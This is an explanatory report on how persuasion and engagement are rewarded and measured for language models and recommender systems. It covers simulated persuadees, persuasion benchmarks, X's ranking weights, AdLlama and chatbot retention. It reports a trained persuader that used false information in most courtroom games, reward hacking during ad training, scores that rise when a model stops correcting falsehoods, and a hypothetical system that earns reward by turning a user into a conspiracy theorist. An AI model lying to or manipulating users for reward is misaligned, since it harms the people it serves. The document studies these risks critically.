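The reward also depends on how a developer measures a simulated persuadee's opinion. Its conversational replies can be misleading, because a language model generates each one to fit the conversation and its assigned role. A persuadee told to be sceptical may keep objecting even after its answer to a direct question has changed, and another may politely concede a point while its answer stays the same.

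Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, therefore ignored the replies when deciding whether persuasion had worked. After each persuasive message, they asked the model a separate yes-or-no question and looked at the probabilities for the first word of its answer. They left the question and answer out of the conversation so that the check could not influence later turns. Liu and colleagues also kept the three questions behind their belief score out of the conversation, by asking them in a copy that they then discarded.

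The check should be separate from the conversation because asking can change the answer. When Huang and colleagues had models state their confidence during the conversation, the models gave way sooner.

A simulated persuadee's replies don't always match the belief it reports. Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and infer the persuadee's opinion from the dialogue alone. On a five-level scale, the experts chose the same level the persuadee had reported in 78% of cases. That is fairly close agreement, but a reward based on the replies would have used the wrong level in about a fifth of these conversations.

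A separate check records the model's stated belief, which may still be nothing like what a person would come to believe. Huang and colleagues tried to persuade six models to abandon correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The simplest methods succeeded on 16% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 95.7% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which usually changed its answer at the first attempt. The Llama model would be nearly useless for training a persuader, because almost any message would earn the reward, and a persuader learns only from differences in reward between messages.

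### Learning to move people or learning the simulator

A persuader that has learned only the quirks of its training partner should do worse with a different partner. Han and colleagues tested two small persuaders on Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in training, and on two models not used in training. The table shows their results in points of agreement out of 100, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
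|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3B, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3B, with ToMAP's two aids | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B, with ToMAP's two aids | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader much better at persuading its training partner and Llama, but worse at persuading Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Training with the same reward and partner made the Llama persuader better at persuading all three. A developer who looked only at the training score would have seen a clear improvement in both persuaders and missed Qwen's decline with Phi-4.

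Liu and colleagues found that their persuader's skill transferred substantially but unevenly to partners it had not trained with. It won full acceptance in 52% of 60 scenarios with its training partner, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With all three partners, it outperformed the untrained persuaders they compared it with.

Varying the training partner seems to help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated jurors who departed from ideal reasoning in specific ways. One rule multiplies the prior probability of guilt, raised to the power α, by the probability of the evidence given guilt, raised to the power β. It does the same for innocence, then scales the two results to add up to 1. An ideal reasoner has α = β = 1. A juror with β below 1 underweights new evidence, and one with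 α below 1 underweights the prior odds. Small persuader models trained on a mixture of jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on ideal reasoners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

All of these tests replace one language model with another, and language models may share weaknesses that people lack. One may be that false information sways them more easily. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom game, false information was among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in the simulated juror's belief, even after adjusting for differences between cases. In the 2025 political experiments with people, by contrast, instructing a model to fabricate did not make it significantly more persuasive. The tasks are very different, but a persuader trained on the juror may have learned to lie to an audience that responds to lies more than people do. After training,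 the persuader used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against one who began by doubting the case.

Testing on people is the only direct way to find out whether a persuader trained on simulated people also persuades real ones. Among these trained persuaders, only El and Zou's sales model was tested this way. It succeeded, but its task suits simulation well because the audience reads two short texts of a familiar kind and picks one. Long conversations give a persuader more chances to find tactics that work only on a model, such as repeating itself to a listener who never gets bored or leaves. A developer could still do most of the training in simulation, test successive versions on new groups of people, and stop when the simulated score keeps rising but the human score does not. Those groups would have to be large to detect small differences between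 versions.

The distinction matters less if the eventual listener is also a language model. El and Zou expect some shoppers to leave purchases to AI assistants, and a seller would then profit from a system that had learned those assistants' quirks.

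## Do automated tests of persuasion measure the same thing?

Which persuader scores best can depend on the simulated persuadee and on the task. A model that argues well about politics may be poor at persuading someone to hand over money. Researchers and AI companies nevertheless report scores on both kinds of task as measures of persuasion.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In three of the original studies, each model had also served as its own persuadee, so a model could have seemed persuasive because it was easy to persuade. Dementaviciute and her colleagues instead used GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o wherever a test needed a judge.

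### What the tests ask a model to do

In Subjective Opinion, the model argues for a claim about a social or political issue, and the score is the change in the persuadee's support as a share of the largest increase possible. In Rewrite Text, which has no persuadee, the model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, and a scoring model trained on human judgements compares the new version with the original. In False Claim, the model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question, and the model succeeds if the persuadee then gives that answer.

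Two of the tests are games from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and has ten turns to get a donation from a persuadee who has $100. The score is the average number of dollars it gets. In MakeMeSay, the model has fifteen turns to make the persuadee say a secret codeword. The model loses if it says the word first, or if the persuadee can identify the word when asked afterwards.

The other four tests are Rationale (justifying a choice between two arguments), Reduce Meat (persuading a simulated person to eat less meat), Benign Request (persuading a reluctant listener to agree to something harmless) and Mislead Debate (defending a wrong answer in a three-way debate).

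### How far the rankings agree

The tests score models in different units, so the researchers compared rankings. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

The average correlation between pairs of the eight reliable tests was 0.25. At that correlation, a model's ranks on two tests typically differ by about 5.3 places out of fifteen (root mean square), compared with about 6.1 if the rankings were random. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

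Noisy tests can disagree even when they measure the same thing. To check for this, the researchers split each test's items into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two halves. Reliability ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 across the eight tests, where 1 is perfect. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, dividing their correlation by √(r₁r₂) estimates what it would be without noise. This correction raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

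The ninth test, Mislead Debate, had a reliability of 0.74, apparently because the researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens. Without the limit, its reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. Removing the limit therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different test.

Most of the agreement between tests came from the weaker models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five mostly more capable models that they accessed through the developers' services. A correlation across only five models is imprecise, and the overall average is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the choice of models, runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the tests might agree moderately on a different set of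 models.

### Ability and willingness

Some models refuse to manipulate people, and a refused attempt scores zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay.

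This count includes only open refusals. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. When it argued as asked, the persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

The score on this test is roughly a product:

score ≈ share of attempts in which the model argues as asked × success rate in those attempts

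For GPT-5.6 Sol that is about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time, the lowest share in the study, would score about 55%. It would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol despite being much less convincing when both attempted to persuade.

Across all fifteen models, the share of paragraphs in which a model declined correlated at −0.81 with its score. Counting only paragraphs that supported the false claim raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% may still overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the falsehoods it defended may have been more plausible than the ones it declined to defend.

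If a developer used such a score as a training reward, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly triple its score by no longer correcting falsehoods, provided its success rate held up on the claims it now declines to defend. The score would rise even though the model's paragraphs were no more convincing. Safety training could also greatly lower a model's score without making it less able to persuade.

### General capability

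More capable models also tend to write better and follow instructions more closely, which helps on most of the tests. Dementaviciute and her colleagues measured general capability with a standard benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The table shows how each reliable test's ranking correlates with capability and with the average ranking on the other eight tests.

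| Test | Task requires manipulation | Correlation with capability | Correlation with other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | No | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | No | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Reduce Meat | No | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite Text | No | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MakeMeSay | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Benign Request | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMePay | Yes | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False Claim | Yes | −0.57 | −0.37 |

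Subjective Opinion ranks the models in almost the same order as a general benchmark would. False Claim ranks the more capable models lower because they decline its task more often.

When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, while the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39. Differences in capability therefore raise the correlation between some tests and lower it between others. The adjustment may remove real persuasive skill, since a model that reasons better probably argues better.

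The five tests that don't require manipulation agreed with one another at 0.56. The three tests that require it agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the other five (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests that don't require manipulation and in the bottom two on all three that do. This split fits the explanation from refusals and capability, but it is only suggestive, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests. After they corrected for that, chance could easily have produced a split this large (p = 0.39).

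### How much depends on the persuadee

These results depend mainly on one simulated persuadee. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sample of two tests, the new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 with the originals, which is fairly reassuring. The Reduce Meat test is less reassuring. In it, GPT-4.1-mini played one character who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade, and the models' rankings with the two characters had a correlation of −0.30.

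The researchers also had to adapt the tests to a common setup, so the results may not hold exactly for the original versions. In Benign Request, for example, they used an instruction for the persuadee to resist, which appears in the released code but not in the published prompt. Without it, the persuadee accepted almost every request.

Even perfect agreement between the tests would not show that they predict how people respond. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides a little evidence on this. It compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. That result fits Claude Fable 5.1's high rankings on tests of open argument better than its low rankings on tests of manipulation, although the experiments were run before its release, on earlier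 models.

### Scoring only the attempt

If scores mix ability with willingness, one remedy is to measure willingness separately. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade evaluation to do this. It covers 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user who initially disagrees. A second model then labels whether each of the first model's messages attempts to persuade, regardless of whether the user's belief changes.

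This kind of test doesn't require exposing real people to arguments for terrorism, and its result doesn't depend on whether a simulated person changes its mind realistically. The labelling model agreed with the majority view of three human labellers on 84% of messages. But it could not reliably judge how hard a model was trying. When the researchers asked for three levels of effort instead of two, its accuracy on GPT-4o's messages fell from 86% to 58%, so the evaluation records only whether a model tried to persuade.

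All ten models in the first study attempted persuasion on every harmless topic. On plainly harmful topics, including mass murder and human trafficking, Claude 4 Opus did so about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in most cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) later found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

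Willingness can change without any change in ability. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on harmful topics was about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o refused 10–40% of requests, depending on the kind of harmful topic, and fine-tuning to remove its safeguards cut this to 0–3%. A low rate is therefore a good sign for the model as released, but weak evidence of what someone could get from it by fine-tuning.

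The evaluation also measures only whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. A model might refuse such instructions and still manipulate users when that helped with some other goal. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study by Zaman and colleagues of how often six models manipulated in six settings. The models' rankings in one setting were almost unrelated to their rankings in another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

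### Persuasion scores in safety frameworks

AI companies use persuasion tests to help judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed it from the tracked risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The company now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that they are measurable. Persuasion meets that criterion poorly if tests disagree this much, but a risk can be serious even when no one can measure it well.

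xAI has continued to use one of OpenAI's games. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay alone, played against a version of Grok 3 Mini. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities did not pose significant risks because it did poorly on a particularly simple test.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model can do badly at smuggling a codeword into a conversation and still be good at changing political opinions. The older Grok 4 won 13% of its games, although more capable models usually do better at this game. The difference could be due to chance, a change in willingness or a loss of skill. xAI reports neither the number of games nor a refusal rate, which would help distinguish these explanations. xAI's card for the later Grok 4.6 lists "behaviors" as a general safety domain but does not name manipulation.

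Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could cause severe harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

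Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with margins of error too wide to rule out either a large increase or none. They think a real increase is more likely. They may be right, but it is safer to conclude that the study was too small to settle the question.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot reasonably detect it. None of the nine tests comes close to covering all of this. MakeMeSay tests covert influence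 over many turns, but it doesn't involve changing any important belief. Subjective Opinion measures belief, but it lets the model argue openly.

Several of the code's rules address the problems above, although it does not prescribe a persuasion test. Signatories must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and their evaluations must have external validity, meaning the results should hold outside the test. Evaluators should have enough support to find refusals that artificially lower capability estimates, and they should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. For False Claim, this would mean reporting GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% and 91% separately as well as the overall score.

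The choice of test could matter most where the code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a risk because a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks of general capability and of the risk itself. If MakeMeSay were the only manipulation benchmark, a model that refused to play would easily meet the risk requirement, however persuasive it was. A new flagship model will usually fail the general capability requirement, but a smaller model trained specifically to persuade might pass.

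## What do clicks, time spent and retention measure?

Engagement data costs platforms almost nothing because they already record clicks, replies and return visits. Survey answers cost more, since developers have to pay people to give them or pay for computing time to simulate them. Companies use engagement records as rewards when they rank posts, write advertisements and choose a chatbot's replies. These records show fairly accurately what people did, but they are weaker evidence of what people thought or whether they were later glad they did it.

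### How a feed scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts by predicting what each user would do with them. In August 2026 it published its ranking code along with the weights it gives to different actions, as Slashdot reported. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, a model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it or report it. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

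score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. A few predictions are amounts instead of probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The table applies four of X's weights to two posts, using invented predictions.

| Prediction | Weight | Photo of a cat | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
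| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 3% → 0.150 |
| Seconds spent looking | 0.004 | 5 → 0.020 | 20 → 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.03% → −0.070 |
| Total | | 0.093 | 0.180 |

The argument ranks higher mainly because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less than half as likely to like it. If the user and the author follow each other, X raises the weight on replies to original posts from 5 to 20, which would favour the argument even more.

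JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what other users have done. It therefore rejects a claim that spread online that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score at all. In the table, the photo's 10% chance of a like adds 0.05, and a predicted report chance of about 1 in 4,700 would cancel it.

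X then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, or by lowering it for repeated posts by the same person. But none of the predictions JOPR lists is about what the user believes. Changing people's minds raises a post's ranking only if those people also tend to reply, share or keep looking.

Platforms also choose the weights and change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about an earlier release. A company that wanted fewer arguments could lower the weight on replies, but to do that sensibly, it would need to know what a reply is worth to the person who writes it.

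### What a click leaves out

Someone who clicks on an article called "Why we should abolish the penny" may already agree, want to argue in the comments, or just be curious. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives similar examples of people replying to posts because they are angry and watching addictive videos out of temptation.

People can also change their minds without clicking. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) distinguishes direct-response advertisements, which ask for an immediate action such as a purchase or a sign-up, from brand advertisements, which try to raise awareness just by being seen. If 3% of viewers click on an advertisement, the click-through rate doesn't show what the other 97% now think of the product.

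When the target is an action, a click can be a much closer measure of it. A charity that wants people to visit its donation page can count the visits. Measuring clicks on an advertisement doesn't require a control group either, since nobody can click on an advertisement they haven't seen.

### AdLlama

Jiang and colleagues at Meta used click-through rates from Facebook to train AdLlama, a language model that writes advertisements. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had learned by imitating example rewrites. Facebook already used this model in a tool that suggested new versions of advertisers' text.

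The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts of their own with the same image and the same target audience. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of these texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of text 1 beating text 2 was

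1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A model trained to predict the click-through rate directly was worse at telling similar texts apart.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it was not trained on, which is not much better than guessing. But some of the winning texts must have won by chance. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and the other 3.1%. After 2,000 views each, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would seem to be wrong about more than a third of such pairs.

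The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximise

r(x, y) − βD − α × length(y)

The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers added the length penalty because the model's texts tended to be too long. Even with these penalties, the reward kept rising after the texts began to get repetitive or irrelevant, a clear case of Goodhart's law. The researchers decided when to stop using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

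In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1%). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The study compared two AI tools, and advertisers could edit or ignore either one's suggestions. Advertisers with AdLlama also used 18.5% more versions of their texts. Facebook tries to show the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

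### Why not reward purchases?

Jiang and colleagues call the click-through rate a proxy for what advertisers want, which is usually purchases. They used clicks because purchases are too rare. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, detecting a rise in the click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 120,000 views of each text. If 2% of the people who click go on to buy, detecting the same proportional rise in purchases takes about 6.3 million views of each text.

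The amount each customer spends adds more noise. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and together they covered $2.8 million of advertising. But the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, the distance, for example, from a loss of 30% to a profit of 70%.

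Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. The advertising costs 20 cents per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale, so the campaign breaks even if sales rise by 40 cents per person. Detecting a 40-cent rise takes about 980,000 people in each group. Distinguishing a campaign that breaks even from one that returns 10% requires detecting a 4-cent difference, which takes about 98 million people in each group.

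An AI developer who trained on sales would have the same problem with every pair of texts. Clicks usually show a much clearer difference between two texts. They matter less than sales, but using them can be reasonable for a company with limited data. However, a text can attract clicks from people who won't buy, for instance by hiding the price, and a reward for clicks will favour that text.

Clicks are noisy too when few people see each text. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models to write product titles for Alibaba's shopping platforms. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views. In an early attempt, their model's titles beat human-written ones in only 42.1% of live comparisons.

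The researchers then gave more weight to larger differences in click-through rate, and to pairs of titles that came out in the same order in a duplicate test. They also had the model imitate a wider range of good titles. Compared with human-written titles, the resulting system raised click-through rates by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. If sellers pay the platform by the click, revenue would rise with clicks, so the revenue gain doesn't show that shoppers bought more.

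### Longer conversations and return visits

A chatbot company can reward long conversations or retention, the share of users who come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), an early example, tested both rewards on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. A chatbot based on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, generated four candidate replies at each turn, and a small reward model trained on users' behaviour selected the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

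The researchers automatically labelled past replies by whether the user sent another message and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They tested reward models trained on each label, and on both together, with new users over thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
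|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer can't assume that a gain on one measure of engagement will carry over to another. The reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. People may keep writing because a reply confused or annoyed them, which lengthens the conversation without giving them a reason to return. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this translated into a rise in retention of over 30%, but conversations grew by only 16.8% in the test that produced the retention figure.

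Engagement also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Choosing replies that users would probably give the top rating, four stars, hardly changed the length of conversations (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5%). About 84% of rated replies already had four stars, so the reward model had little to learn from the ratings. Avoiding replies that would get one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

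None of this shows whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it longer and come back more often, but they did not check whether returning users were happier with the app or with their lives.

### The case for engagement

Platforms have good reasons to use engagement. It covers nearly everyone who uses the product, whereas few people answer surveys. It also reflects how people choose to spend their time, which can differ from their stated preferences, as when someone says they want documentaries and then watches comedies. A platform that ranked only by stated preferences might serve people worse than one that also used engagement.

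In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based feed than with one that showed the newest posts first. If time spent is a fair guide to what people want, they preferred the engagement-based feed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this by asking users about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

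Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets hostile to the other political side were also more common across the whole ranked feed.

These results give the platforms some support, since ranking by engagement did a little better overall than showing the newest tweets, though that is a weak baseline. It did worse on politics, where people may reply to or linger on tweets they would rather not see. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and X has since changed its ranking system, so the exact figures may not apply today.

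The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference, meaning what people said they wanted. They took each person's roughly twenty tweets and kept the ten with the highest ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a more comfortable feed that is also more one-sided. (With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few polite ones from the other side.)

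### Inferring value from one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt proposed to keep using engagement data, but to learn from it how much evidence each action gives about value. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact, so a user either valued a Twitter notification or didn't. The ideal score is the probability that the user valued the notification, given everything the user did.

Nobody can observe value directly, so the method needs an anchor variable, which is one action with a nearly certain meaning. The researchers chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on a notification they value.

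A simplified version shows how this helps to interpret other actions. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. Among notifications they replied to, they press it on only 0.5%. Then a quarter of the notifications with replies (0.5 divided by 2) were ones they didn't value, and the other three quarters were ones they did. In general,

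P(valued | action) = 1 − b/u

where b is how often people press the button on notifications that received the action, and u is how often they press it on notifications they don't value. Finding u requires an assumption about how many notifications people value overall, and the researchers assumed half.

This simple version goes wrong with clicks, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". When the researchers' model ignored that connection, it gave a clicked notification only a 32% chance of being valued, as if clicking were a bad sign. Including the connection raised the figure to 65%. The corrected model gave 93% for a reply and 95% for looking at the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

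The model could also learn from combinations of actions. A long stay in the app indicated a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the app from a notification on their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked on the notification while already in the app, since they might have stayed for other reasons. A formula that adds separate weights for each action would not capture this difference.

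The results depend heavily on the anchor. A video that someone watches for an hour and later regrets watching will count as valuable if it never annoys them enough to press the button. The researchers checked that the model's conclusions looked sensible but did not compare them with users' own ratings.

### Asking people whether they will return

Surveys can supply a more direct measure. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a survey in which Meta asked some users of a video feed, after a video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day.

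A model that used only behaviour and background information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the survey question raised its accuracy to 83%. Two other questions, about whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that asking people about their future behaviour helps to predict it. In a model that already included people's past behaviour, their judgements of whether a video was worth their time added almost nothing to the prediction of whether they would return. This suggests that coming back and finding something worthwhile are partly separate.

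Meta could not survey everyone about every video, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the survey answers. The feed then promoted videos with a high predicted score and demoted those with a low one. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and users marked videos "not interested" 2.6% less often. The change seems to have made the feed slightly less annoying without reducing visits.

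Platforms can therefore sometimes improve engagement and satisfaction together. But the question is about users' intention to return, and the researchers tested it mainly by checking whether people did return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish effects on users' longer-term value.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Retention is an imperfect guide to value because people also return to things they don't enjoy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI companions in randomised trials with 3,534 people. They adjusted the models' internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" the models were, meaning how much they tended to encourage people to treat them as social partners.

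The researchers distinguished liking (how engaging or pleasant people found the conversations) from wanting (the desire to seek them out or continue them). Gausen, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the study, says that over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

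A company that measured only return visits would record the increase in wanting as an improvement. It could also build a relationship-seeking chatbot unintentionally, because moderately relationship-seeking models had the most immediate appeal and created the strongest attachment. The study shows that retention and enjoyment can move in opposite directions, at least for AI companions. It doesn't show how far a real product would move toward relationship-seeking, because Kirk and colleagues did not train their models on engagement.

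A platform might answer that users who don't like what they get can stop using it, and its algorithm will then learn to offer something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm's objective is to maximise total time.

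Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 20 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 10. If the person always watches whatever appears, the algorithm will keep showing the tempting one. It will favor the rewarding video only if the person turns down the tempting one more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up any enjoyment the tempting video would have brought, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead.

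Shirali finds that even a small button for signalling disinterest can make this much easier, as long as pressing it takes some effort and the algorithm responds to it. The person can then object without stopping watching. Whether a system rewarded for engagement would also learn to change what people want is a separate question.

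## Do systems rewarded for engagement or approval learn to influence their users?

A recommender system can get more clicks by becoming better at finding what people like, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. A reward based on clicks reinforces both. A reward creates an influence incentive when every best strategy for earning it changes people's beliefs or preferences from what they would otherwise have been. A system may still not act on this incentive, for instance because it never tries a strategy that works.

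### How influence can pay

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains the incentive to influence users with a hypothetical user, Bob. At each step, an AI system either exposes Bob to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. The reward is Bob's evaluation at that moment, similar to a click or a like. He rates the first exposure −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates every further exposure +100.

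If doing nothing scores 0, a system that exposes Bob to conspiracy theories for H steps earns a total of

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

That comes to −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. Influencing Bob therefore yields a net gain in reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead, and the gain grows with each additional step.

Many systems have no fixed number of steps and instead multiply each later reward by another factor of γ. Influencing Bob indefinitely is then worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive when γ is above 0.5. Designers who want a system to weight long-term rewards heavily often set γ around 0.99.

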